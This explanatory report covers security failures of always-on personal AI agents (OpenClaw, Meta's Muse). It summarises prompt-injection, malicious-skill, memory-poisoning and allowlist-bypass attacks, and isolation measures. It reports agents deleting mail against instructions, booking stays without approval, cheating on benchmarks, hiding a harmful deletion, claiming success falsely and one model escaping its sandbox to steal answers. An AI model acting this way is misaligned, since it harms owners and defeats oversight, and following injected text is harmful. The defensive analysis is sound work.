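In another kind of failure, the agent Muse reportedly gave people information that seemed to belong to someone else. Paul reviewed more than two dozen posts by Meta employees about undesired behaviour. In early November, Muse added two bank balances to the messages about tides and weather that it usually sent one employee for fishing, 2,722.58 dollars at Capital One and 5,899.57 dollars at Charles Schwab. He wrote that he had never shared a bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and feared that he was seeing another person's information.

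Other employees received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made, career advice they hadn't sought and orders they hadn't placed. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘An extreme privacy violation’* that Muse offered to message a seller about a coffee table in what one employee called "not my conversation". Another employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

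Meta's spokesperson said many of the apparent account mix-ups were hallucinations, meaning the model had made the information up, and that the company had already dealt with them. In early November, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team had written to colleagues that built-in prompts push Muse to engage its users between sessions, and that it appeared to invent messages in response. He added that these messages tended towards "the most uncomfortable topics", such as finances and security.

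This explanation fits how these agents work, since a model that has to produce an update when there is no news may make up a plausible one. The exact cents don't show that the balances were real, because a model can generate precise numbers as easily as round ones. Muse's separate virtual machines should also make it harder for one user's data to reach another, although a fault elsewhere in the service could send a message to the wrong account.

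Reuters could not establish whether Muse was giving people other users' information or making it up. Meta said "many" of the messages were hallucinations, which leaves some unexplained. That statement also doesn't explain the Airbnb booking. If the booking was real, the agent spent money without the approval that Meta says it seeks before a purchase. The Reuters tests also reproduced Muse's access to Signal messages, and those messages were real.

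The posts don't show how common any of this is. Many came from a group where employees report problems to the team that builds Muse, so the group would contain few accounts of the agent working properly.

An invented balance is less serious for the owner than a leak, but it can still do harm. The employee noticed the error because Muse had no information about his bank accounts. Someone who had connected a bank account might have believed the wrong figure and paid a bill from an account that couldn't cover it.

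### How long a mistake can continue

Yue discovered her problem within minutes because she was reading the agent's messages as it worked, but often nobody is reading them. If the clean-up had started at 11 p.m. and she hadn't looked at her phone until 7 a.m., it could have continued for eight hours, and OpenClaw's default timer would have fired 16 times. A repeating error can also run up a bill for model use overnight.

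The delay matters most when recovery has a deadline. If the agent deletes an old contract in February and the owner first looks for it in April, it may be too late to restore it from the trash. A leaked API key may have no safe period, since anyone who finds it can use it until the owner cancels it.

Agents do little to shorten the delay themselves. In *OSWorld 2.0*, every model analysed spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. The agent may also report success, as it reasonably would after deleting the backup in the tidying example. If it saves that report to its memory files, it will assume in later sessions that the job went well.

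### How much models differ

The newest large comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched publicly in December 2026. It measures cheating, or reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task without properly doing it. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
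|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Anthropic models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so an OpenClaw user's choice of model could matter a great deal. Rates also differ among Google's own models, so users can't judge a model by its company alone.

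However, an agent can cheat without touching anything it shouldn't, for example by sorting only the first page of an inbox and reporting that it sorted everything. Yue's agent instead cleared out mail against her instruction. It still stayed within its technical permissions, because she had given it access that allowed deletion.

Cheating and overeager behavior can overlap. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts any action outside a task's scope or against its explicit rules as cheating, which would include much of what Qu and colleagues call overeager. A low score on Gray Swan's test is therefore encouraging,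 but it doesn't measure how often a model would delete the wrong emails.

### What better models can fix

Better models should make many of these failures rarer. They may invent fewer facts, infer more accurately what an owner wants left alone and recognise when a step is hard to undo. Better harnesses can stop the agent promptly on command and keep the owner's rules intact when earlier context is summarised. The owner's choice of access limits how much damage the remaining failures can do.

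| Failure | What a better model or harness could improve | What depends on access |
|---|---|---|
| Invented bank balance | How often the agent makes one up | Whether it can also move money |
| Lost instruction | Whether the rule survives compaction | Whether the agent can delete anything |
| Excessive tidying | How well it judges what to keep | Which files it can change |
| Private file sent to the wrong person | Whether it notices what the file contains | Whether it can read the file and send it |

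Rare failures add up in software that runs all day. If one wake-up in a thousand led to an unwanted action, an OpenClaw agent running at the default interval would take one or two such actions a month.

Much of the access may also be unnecessary. *TClone* (2026) measured what agents used on a computer during tasks such as browsing and coding, and found that they touched only a tiny fraction of the available files. It is harder to predict which files a new task will need.

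Yue had asked for suggestions, which an agent that could only read her mail could have supplied. Even if that agent had then lost her instruction, it could not have deleted the emails. Yue would have had to delete them herself, or grant the extra permission after checking the list.

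## How can an outsider turn an agent against its user?

Summer Yue's agent deleted her mail by mistake, but an attacker can deliberately make an agent do the same. The attacker often doesn't need to break into anything, because an agent that sorts mail reads whatever strangers send. In an attack called prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them. An attacker can also publish a malicious skill, take over an installation whose controls are open to the internet, or plant a false note in the agent's memory.

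### Why a model mistakes text for instructions

The model reads the owner's request and the latest email as parts of one context. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that models are useful because they follow instructions in text, but they can't reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. If an email asks the assistant to forward the owner's password-reset messages to some address and then delete them, the model may do it.

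Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, in which a website's database runs text typed into a form as a command. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent separation. Developers can mark which part of the context came from the owner and train the model to prioritize that part, but this only makes the model less likely to follow the email's instructions.

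Telling the agent to ignore every instruction in an email wouldn't work, because the owner wants it to handle many of them. In the earlier example, the landlord emails the tenant and asks them to pay 84 dollars and then reply. A forged version might differ only in the account number.

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants. Alibaba Cloud has used a similar technique. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the company sent agents prompts asking for their operating instructions and data from the user's machine, as part of its measures against abuse. It says it will stop.

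People who use a chatbot mostly choose what to show it, but an always-on agent opens new mail by itself at any hour, so an attacker may need only the owner's email address to reach it. If the first message fails, the attacker can reword it and try again the next day.

### The lethal trifecta

How much an injected instruction can do depends on the agent's permissions. An attacker can steal data when an agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An ordinary email connection can provide all three, since the stored messages are private, anyone can write to the inbox, and the agent may be able to send replies.

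The theft needs every one of these abilities, so removing any one of them blocks it. An owner can check for them without guessing what an attacker might write. But the ability to send data out is harder to remove than it looks. Willison points out that any tool that makes a web request, loads an image or offers a link can carry stolen data, for instance in the web address. An agent that can't send email but can browse freely could still leak the contents of the mailbox.

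He lists more than a dozen products affected since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. Their makers fixed almost all of these problems quickly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. No single company can do this for people who combine tools from different sources, as OpenClaw users do.

Blocking data theft also leaves other kinds of harm, as these examples for an email agent show.

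| What the owner removes | Example | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The agent browses from an empty machine with no logins | It fills in forms with spam or runs up a bill for model use |
| Untrusted content | The agent reads mail only from approved senders | Someone who has hacked an approved sender's account can still reach it |
| A way to send data out | The agent can sort mail but can't send it or browse | It deletes messages or gives the owner a false summary |

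Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" and says an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: the ability to process untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should at least be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

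Adding "change things" covers deletions and purchases, which the trifecta leaves out. Willison praised the rule for this in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), but he soon added a correction. The rule allows an agent to read untrusted text and change things if it has no private data, and such an agent may still do harm.

Meta's rule fits always-on agents badly. Meta acknowledges that the rule is hard to apply to background processes, where asking a person for approval may be disruptive or ineffective. An agent that answers mail overnight is one such process. Muse asks for approval before it sends an email or buys something, which is the kind of supervision the rule calls for. Meta also warns that a user may confirm a warning without reading it, and that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes.

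### Malicious skills

An attacker can also persuade the owner to install a skill whose instructions or code are malicious. ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace for skills, attracted attackers soon after the agent became popular.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign called ClawHavoc, which Koi Security disclosed on 1 February 2026. Within four days, analysts had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Anyone with a text file and an account more than a week old could publish a skill. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular skills and inflated their download counts and ratings, so that they appeared above the real ones. The malicious skills installed programs that stole saved browser passwords, API keys and data from cryptocurrency wallets.

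A malicious skill usually does something useful as well. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) examined 82 such skills, each combining a harmless cover story with a hidden function. Most either searched the computer for credentials and sent them elsewhere or, in 34 cases, ran a harmful program during setup. Others copied every message the owner sent to the agent or switched off the agent's safety controls.

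Counts of malicious skills differ widely, partly because researchers looked in different places and used different standards of proof. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) cites records from the ClawHub marketplace, while *MalSkillBench* (2026) recovered skills that the marketplace had already removed, then had people verify them. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) ran suspicious skills in an isolated environment and counted only those that behaved maliciously. *MalSkills* (2026) combined an automated scan with manual review. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites another early count, from the networking company Cisco.

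| Source | Where it looked | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Secure Agent Skills* | ClawHub, early February 2026 | At least 1,184 |
| Cisco, cited in *SKILLLITE* | ClawHub | More than 800, about 20% of the total |
| *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* | ClawHub, with more than 5,700 skills | 335 |
| *MalSkillBench* | ClawHub, including removed skills | 703, from 50 accounts |
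| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 25,187 skills on skills.rest | 21 |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 skills from seven marketplaces | 400 |

The high early share reflects a small marketplace under a concentrated attack. In the broadest scan, about one skill in 375 was malicious, though the scanner may have missed some. The chance that an owner's next download is malicious differs from that rate, because attackers try to push their skills to the top of the listings. Of the 400 malicious skills, 262 came from three marketplaces that already had security checks.

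*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) examined how much help owners get in choosing skills. ClawHub had 65,175 skills in June 2026, almost twice as many as three months earlier, and 78% had neither a star nor a comment. About 85% of the readable skills contained text suggesting that they needed powerful access, such as to shell commands, the network or credentials. Many legitimate skills need such access, so one can infer little from this about how many are dangerous.

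A clean result from an automated scanner is weak evidence that a skill is safe. ClawHub displays results from three scanners, which disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all checked. Two people with experience in software security then judged a sample of 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. When the sample is weighted to represent a pool of 276 skills, the best scanner caught 61% of the skills the reviewers flagged and the worst caught 22%. The reviewers would also have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. A flag meant that a skill deserved a closer look, so these figures don't show how many malicious skills the scanners missed.

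### Exposed control servers

*ASTELD* (2026) explains that OpenClaw's gateway should communicate only within the owner's computer, but many owners expose it to the public internet. Some do this deliberately, and others through a configuration error or by running the agent in the cloud.

Someone who takes over the gateway can give the agent orders directly and use whatever access its owner has granted. Even a model that resists prompt injection perfectly wouldn't stop them, because they don't need to trick it.

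SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 exposed OpenClaw installations in the first 24 hours of scanning. The company, which sells security services, saw the number keep growing, though such counts usually fall as people install fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives an early total of 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses. Attackers could take over 12,812 of the installations remotely.

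The share that was vulnerable in some way is less clear. Infosecurity Magazine puts it at 63% and SecurityScorecard at 35.4%. SecurityScorecard updated its figures every 15 minutes, and the two percentages may also cover different kinds of flaw.

*ASTELD* cites reports of about 500,000 exposed installations by late March, more than 15,000 of them directly exploitable. If the scans are comparable, exposure grew about twelvefold while the number open to easy takeover grew by less than a fifth, which would suggest that most newer installations lacked the known flaws. Exposed installations haven't necessarily been compromised. In the early scan, Infosecurity Magazine reports, SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the 40,214 exposed installations, a little over 1%, to earlier breach activity.

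*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April. Of these, 121 concerned the gateway, and seven of those were critical. The total partly reflects close scrutiny, since 73 advisories came from one coordinated audit.

*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an attacker take over an OpenClaw installation through a link. OpenClaw accepted a gateway address contained in the link and connected to it without asking. The attacker could use this to obtain the owner's access token, a credential for the gateway, and then control the agent and run programs on the owner's computer.

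### Poisoned memory and the live OpenClaw test

If an agent has persistent memory, an attack can outlast the session in which it happened. An agent that saves an attacker's false statement as a fact will read it again later, even if the email that contained it is gone and the owner's request is ordinary. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, using methods that included poisoned memory.

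In *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), Wang, Tu and colleagues tested this kind of attack in April 2026 on a working OpenClaw installation, which ran on a Mac mini and was connected to Gmail, the payments service Stripe and the computer's files. They owned all the accounts, kept Stripe in test mode and sent emails only to addresses they controlled.

The researchers divided what OpenClaw keeps between sessions into three kinds: knowledge (the long-term memory in MEMORY.md), identity (the files that describe the agent, its owner and its rules) and capability (the installed skills). An attack had two stages. The researchers planted something in one of these places, then sent a request to trigger the harmful action. The two stages took place in separate sessions, except in tests that planted a claim in the current conversation.

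Three of the attacks illustrate the differences:

- In a knowledge attack, a false note recorded a habit of issuing refunds. When a later message asked for the usual refunds, the agent issued a batch without asking. Without the note, it asked for confirmation.
- In an identity attack, the owner's profile listed an attacker's web address as a backup location. The agent then uploaded credentials there when it received a request to back up its settings.
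- In a capability attack, a skill that looked up internet addresses worked as advertised, but its script also deleted the agent's own files in the background.

In six of the 12 harm scenarios, the agent disclosed private information: access credentials, customer records, the owner's location, a passport scan, work emails or psychiatric notes. In the other six, it did damage that would be hard to undo: it cancelled all the owner's Stripe subscriptions, issued refunds, deleted its workspace, permanently deleted recent emails, or sent emails in the owner's name that ended a contract or gave an attacker control of a cloud account.

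Each of the four models faced 88 cases five times, for a total of 1,760 attempts. Twelve of the cases had nothing planted, 24 tested knowledge, 26 tested identity and 26 tested skills. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent carried out the harmful action. The researchers checked for outside evidence, such as a delivered email or a refund recorded in Stripe.

| What the researchers poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
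|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Skills | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |

The average rate of harmful actions rose from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%, depending on what the researchers had poisoned. Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model, but its rate still more than tripled, from 10.0% to between 33% and 55%. The choice of model matters, since Opus 4.6 was about half as likely as Sonnet 4.5 to act on a poisoned memory. Opus 4.6's starting rate is imprecise, because it represents only six harmful actions in 60 attempts.

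The models rarely refused to save a false memory, accepting 87.5% to 100% of the knowledge changes, compared with 65.4% to 96.2% of the identity changes. Once a claim was in the long-term memory file, the models acted on it in about 91% of cases on average. Opus 4.6 acted on a claim in 80% of cases when it was in the memory file, but in only 40% when it appeared earlier in the same conversation, so placing text in the file seems to make it more persuasive.

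For skills, the result depended on whether the attack was in the text or in the code.

| Model | Harmful instructions in the skill's text | Harmful code in the skill's script |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3% | 100.0% |

Opus 4.6 almost always ignored malicious instructions in a skill's description but ran the skill's malicious script every time. OpenClaw doesn't require the model to read a script before running it, so even a model that is good at spotting suspicious text may miss the malicious code. GPT-5.4 did better on scripts because it sometimes read them first and refused to run them.

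### How well the defences worked

Wang and colleagues tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5. One added facts to the agent's memory, for example that refunds can't be reversed. Another added rules to its identity files, such as confirming before it acts on outside services. The third was GuardianClaw, a security skill with a checklist for consequential actions. Before taking one, the agent checks whether the owner clearly requested it, whether it can be undone, and whether words like "routine" make it sound less serious than it is.

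| Defence | Nothing planted | Knowledge | Identity | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Facts in memory | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Rules in identity files | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| GuardianClaw | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

GuardianClaw worked best in every case, but attacks through skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time. The checklist can influence whether the model runs a script, but it cannot control what the script does once it is running. The researchers conclude that protection against malicious code has to come from outside the model, such as isolating scripts or requiring a person to approve them.

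The GuardianClaw skill also had to be loaded at the start of each session. When the researchers only installed it, the agent didn't open it by itself, even before sensitive actions, so the skill gave little protection. Attacks still succeeded 77.0% of the time on average, compared with 87.7% without any defence.

The researchers also tested a measure they call file protection on all four models. It instructs the agent to show the owner any lasting change to its memory or identity files and wait for approval before saving it. This cut the share of malicious changes the agents accepted from 87.0% to 5.0%. It also cut the share of legitimate changes they accepted, such as noting a contact's details, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. Sonnet 4.5 accepted malicious changes slightly more often than legitimate ones, 16.8% against 13.2%.

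Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and the agent's ability to learn. The figures for legitimate changes are low partly because the instruction told the agent to wait for an answer and the test counted only what it saved. If an owner had answered, many of the legitimate changes would presumably have gone through, but each would have meant interrupting the owner. The agents treated nearly all changes alike, so the owner would have to tell good ones from bad. File protection doesn't cover skills, and it is only text that the model reads.

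Security researchers designed all the cases by hand to be plausible, so the percentages don't estimate how often owners will suffer such attacks. The test software also sent its prompts through Telegram, as an owner might. A stranger writing by email might find it harder to plant a false note in the agent's memory, so the success rates for planting could be too high for email attacks.

The study counted an attack as failed if the agent refused, asked a question or requested confirmation, which assumes that the owner would then have said no. The researchers tested each kind of poisoning separately and expect a combination to work better. Apart from file protection, the defences may perform differently on models other than Sonnet 4.5.

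All the models date from early 2026 or before, and providers have since replaced them. Anthropic, for example, released Opus 5 in July and a further upgrade on 9 November, which it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Do newer models resist better?

Newer models resist ordinary prompt injection much better. VentureBeat reports that in February tests where Opus 4.6 operated a computer through the screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so results in one setting may not predict results in another.

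Opus 5 did far better. Attacks failed in all 129 browser scenarios Anthropic tested, according to The Decoder. On a broader test from Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external test of this kind. The browser result applies to Anthropic's own software, so someone who connects Opus 5 to OpenClaw may not get the same protection.

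Developers' claims about their defences call for some caution. In October 2025, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapted after each failure. According to Willison, the attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. In a contest with a $20,000 prize fund, the 500 participants between them defeated all 12.

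Opus 5's low rates may also depend on what the attacks try to achieve. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared standard attacks with ones that push the agent towards a wrong result close to what the user wanted. Such an attack might change the account number on a landlord's bill. On one set of agent tasks, the standard attacks succeeded on the first try in 0.7% of cases against Opus 5 and 0.8% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks that aimed close to the user's goal succeeded on the first try in 3.4% of cases against Opus 5 and 13.7% against Sol, and within three tries in 7.5% and 32.4%.

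Someone who runs an agent on a cheaper model may get even less protection. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested mostly older and smaller models, found an average attack success rate of 19.6%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest rate, 41.9%. Newer models weren't always safer. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded in 26.3% of cases, more than three times as often as attacks on the smaller GPT-5 Nano.

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reports much worse results for OpenAI's GPT-6 generation when the models controlled physical robots. Attacks delivered through content in the robot's surroundings or inputs succeeded 82% to 91% of the time. Controlling a robot is very different from sorting mail, and the percentages could come from as few as eleven test cases per setting. Even so, the results make it unsafe to assume that a model that resists attacks in a browser will also resist them in other tasks.

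Malicious code remains a serious weakness for agents. *APEX-Harm* (2026) tested agents in shared workplaces and found several models highly resistant to injected text. But attacks that replaced a script the agent needed for its task succeeded in 81% to 84% of cases on average, and attacks that supplied a generic script succeeded in 73%. Two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, ran the harmful code every time.

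As in the OpenClaw test, these attacks usually worked because the agent ran scripts without checking what they did. Opus 5 was a partial exception. It inspected unfamiliar program files more thoroughly before running them, and attacks using those files succeeded less often than ones using compiled Python scripts.

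## How much safety do isolation and narrower access buy, and at what cost?

Agents often run scripts without checking them, so some of the protection has to come from limits that hold whatever the model does. The owner can isolate the agent by running it where it can't access their computer, or give it credentials with fewer permissions. Anthropic describes the aim as capping the "blast radius", the damage a failure could do. It says better models and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the possible damage grows as agents gain access.

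### What isolation can't contain

Isolation protects the files and programs on the owner's computer, but not the accounts the agent can log in to. If an owner moves an agent from a laptop to a rented virtual machine and connects the same mailbox, a malicious script can no longer delete the photos on the laptop, but a hijacked agent can still forward years of email because its login also works from the new machine.

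Isolated agents can also affect each other. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, describes agents in separate sandboxes that changed each other's behavior by leaving instructions in a shared store of software packages. Green argues that personal agents such as Muse could pass on instructions in the same way through email or WhatsApp, which would be enough for an attack that spreads by itself. He does not claim that such an attack has happened among Muse users.

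The table lists the main limits. Owners can combine them, and each one fails in a different place.

| Limit | Harm it contains | Harm it leaves | Tasks it prevents or hampers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account on the same computer | Reading or changing the owner's private files | Misuse of shared folders; flaws that give the agent administrator rights | Working in the owner's open programs |
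| Separate computer | Damage to the main computer | Misuse of accounts signed in there; attacks on other devices on the home network | Using files nobody has copied over |
| Container | Damage outside the folders it can use | Damage inside those folders; flaws in the shared operating system | Using ordinary desktop programs |
| Cloud virtual machine | Damage to the main computer and home network | Misuse of connected accounts; access by the provider | Using local files and programs |
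| Read-only credentials | Deleting, sending and editing | Leaks of anything the agent can read | Replying to mail, moving meetings |
| Time-limited credentials | Use of a stolen credential after it expires | Misuse before then | Unattended work after expiry |
| One-time payment card | Reuse of a stolen card number | A wrong purchase | Bank transfers, many recurring payments |
| List of allowed commands | Commands not on the list | Harmful uses of listed commands | Installing or trying anything new |
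| List of allowed sites | Sending data to unknown servers | Leaks through listed sites | Open-ended research and shopping |
| Logs and rollback | Lasting loss of files or settings | Sent messages, leaked data, most payments | Few, though a restore also undoes good work |

### Separate machines, containers and virtual machines

A separate user account is the easiest form of isolation to set up. The operating system normally stops one user's programs from opening another user's private files, so an agent with its own account can't read the owner's documents unless the owner shares them. Both accounts still run on the same operating system, so a serious flaw in it could remove the barrier between them.

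A container gives a program its own view of files and network connections, but it shares the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker has to break through an extra layer. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a correctly configured virtual machine provides excellent isolation but has high performance overhead, while containers have less overhead and their protection depends on the setup. For example, a container with access to the owner's entire home folder provides very little protection.

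VentureBeat's *How to test OpenClaw without giving an autonomous agent shell access* describes Moltworker, software from the internet company Cloudflare that runs OpenClaw in a small virtual machine and destroys the machine when the task ends. This removes any malicious program an attacker installed on it. However, an always-on agent needs its memory the next day, so Moltworker keeps encrypted storage that remains after the machine is gone. A false note in that storage would carry over to the next machine.

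Isolation can also fail outright. Willison writes that in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox during a cybersecurity test and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers. OpenAI had switched off the model's safeguards and given it a hacking task, so the conditions were very different from those of an agent sorting mail. But a capable model may be able to find flaws in its sandbox, which matters for people who choose a sandbox because they don't trust the model.

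### Credentials that allow less

Least privilege is the security rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, includes the rule in a case study on running OpenClaw. The case study draws on the experience of companies such as Grab and Tencent.

When an owner connects an email account to an agent, the mail service usually gives the agent a token, a credential that covers certain operations. The service checks the token at every request, so if the token allows only reading, the service rejects requests to delete messages, even if the agent has lost its instructions or an attacker controls it.

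A short-lived token limits how long a thief can use it. If a token lasts one hour and an attacker copies it at 2 a.m., it is useless after 3 a.m. But an always-on agent has to keep working after the token expires, so its harness usually needs a way to get a new one, and an attacker who controls the harness can do the same. Limiting a hijacked agent therefore requires ending the permission itself. An owner who pays bills in the first five days of the month could connect the bank account only on those days, which cuts the exposed time by five sixths but requires the owner to remember to reconnect it.

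*If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a version of this conflict in an agent that helps keep Microsoft's cloud services running. Human review made the agent safer but limited how much it could do alone, while permanent credentials let it work alone at greater risk. Microsoft sought a compromise by moving control from the model to the software around it.

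One such control hides credentials from the agent. Willison explains how this works in Deno Sandbox, a service for running untrusted code. Programs in the sandbox see a placeholder instead of the API key. When a program sends a request to an approved address, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key. A malicious script can send the placeholder to its author, who can't use it outside the sandbox. But while the script is running, it can send its own requests to the approved address, and the proxy will add the real key to those too.

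A one-time payment card works on a similar principle, since a thief who steals its number after the purchase can't use it. The card doesn't help if the agent buys the wrong item, or if a hijacked agent makes the first purchase itself. It can also cause trouble at hotels that ask to see the same card at check-in.

### Lists of allowed commands and sites

An attacker can get around a list of allowed commands by using a listed command to run a forbidden one, as IBM's researchers found. Snowflake's Cortex Agent, for example, did not ask a person before running "cat", which normally just displays a file. PromptArmor's researchers hid an instruction in a code project that made the agent run a "cat" command containing a second command, which downloaded and ran a malicious program. Snowflake has fixed this flaw. Willison, who reported the case, considers such lists inherently unreliable and prefers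 to assume that an agent's command can do anything the agent's process is allowed to do.

Replacing the list with an AI model that judges each command doesn't fully solve the problem. Claude Code's "auto mode" makes these judgements so the programmer doesn't have to. The security researcher Johann Rehberger got around it by having Claude unpack an archive that contained a malicious file with the same name as a standard Python component. When Claude then ran an innocent-looking program, Python loaded the malicious file instead of the standard component. Rehberger put the success rate at 80%. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

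Lists of allowed sites are easier to enforce, because a proxy outside the agent can block every other address. They are useful for narrow jobs such as updating a calendar, which may need only two or three addresses. An agent that compares holiday prices may need hundreds that nobody can name in advance.

Stolen data can also leave through a permitted site. Anthropic missed one such route in its own products, where files could leave through the company's file-upload address. Connected services can also move a lot of data. In *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem*, James (2026), a web developer, describes asking the agent to archive every file it could see and put the archive in his Google Drive. The archive was 6.8 gigabytes unpacked and included the agent's memory files, logs and some key files for logging in to other machines.

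James had asked for the files and did not break out of the container, so the transfer wasn't a theft. But a rule would have to check which account receives the files, not just the site's address, to distinguish the owner's Drive from an attacker's.

### Logs and rollback

A log lets the owner find out what an agent did, and a backup lets the owner undo some of it. Both work best when stored where the agent can't change them, since an attacker who controls the agent could otherwise edit the log or delete the backup.

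OpenClaw's owners can back up just its workspace folder, which saves the agent's working files without its credentials. Backing up the whole OpenClaw folder makes restoring the agent faster, but that backup also contains login tokens, which make it a target for theft.

Suppose an attacker plants a false note on Tuesday and the owner notices strange behaviour on Friday. Thursday's backup contains the note, so the owner would have to restore Monday's and lose everything useful the agent has learned since. The owner also has to replace any credentials the attacker may have copied, because restoring files doesn't cancel them. Blocking changes before the agent saves them would avoid some of this work, but in Wang and colleagues' test of that approach, the agents also blocked most legitimate notes.

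### How Meta built Muse

Muse combines many of these limits. Each owner's virtual machine is divided into two areas. A container, which Sheasha calls a cell, holds the harness, the owner's workspace and the programs the agent runs. Security services and more sensitive data are kept outside it. A program can have administrator rights inside the cell but only an ordinary user's rights outside it. The cell also blocks some requests to the operating system that could help an attacker break out.

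Meta expects hostile text to enter the cell, so it put important checks outside it. One service uses separate models and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to inspect the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and other threats.

Another outside process, Sentinel, controls every connection between the agent and the internet. When Muse tries to send something out, Sentinel allows or blocks it under an existing policy, or asks the owner if no policy covers the action, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (2026). The agent can't override the result.

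Meta's Muse agent works with surrogate tokens instead of real passwords and payment details, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026). Meta also promises owners a complete record of what Muse has done and plans to do, so an owner who checks it may be able to stop a scheduled action as well as find an old mistake.

Sheasha expects Meta's design to make Muse's mistakes rarer and less damaging, but he writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes" and that attackers will sometimes reach it through the data it reads. Meta also offers outside researchers up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user.

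The design also requires owners to trust Meta. Sheasha says the machine sends out limited data for telemetry and for the model to process. According to SiliconANGLE, Meta's rules forbid staff from looking inside owners' machines, but David Singleton, a Meta vice-president, told Wired that the company technically could. By default, Meta can also use what people send to its models, though Axios says owners can turn this off.

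### What has tested the design

*Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Meta found several ways out of the virtual machines that isolate its agents, at least one of which could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive internal databases. Some were flaws in the Linux software that runs the machines. According to an internal post, repair work began on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, and included restricting which network addresses the agents' host computers could contact.

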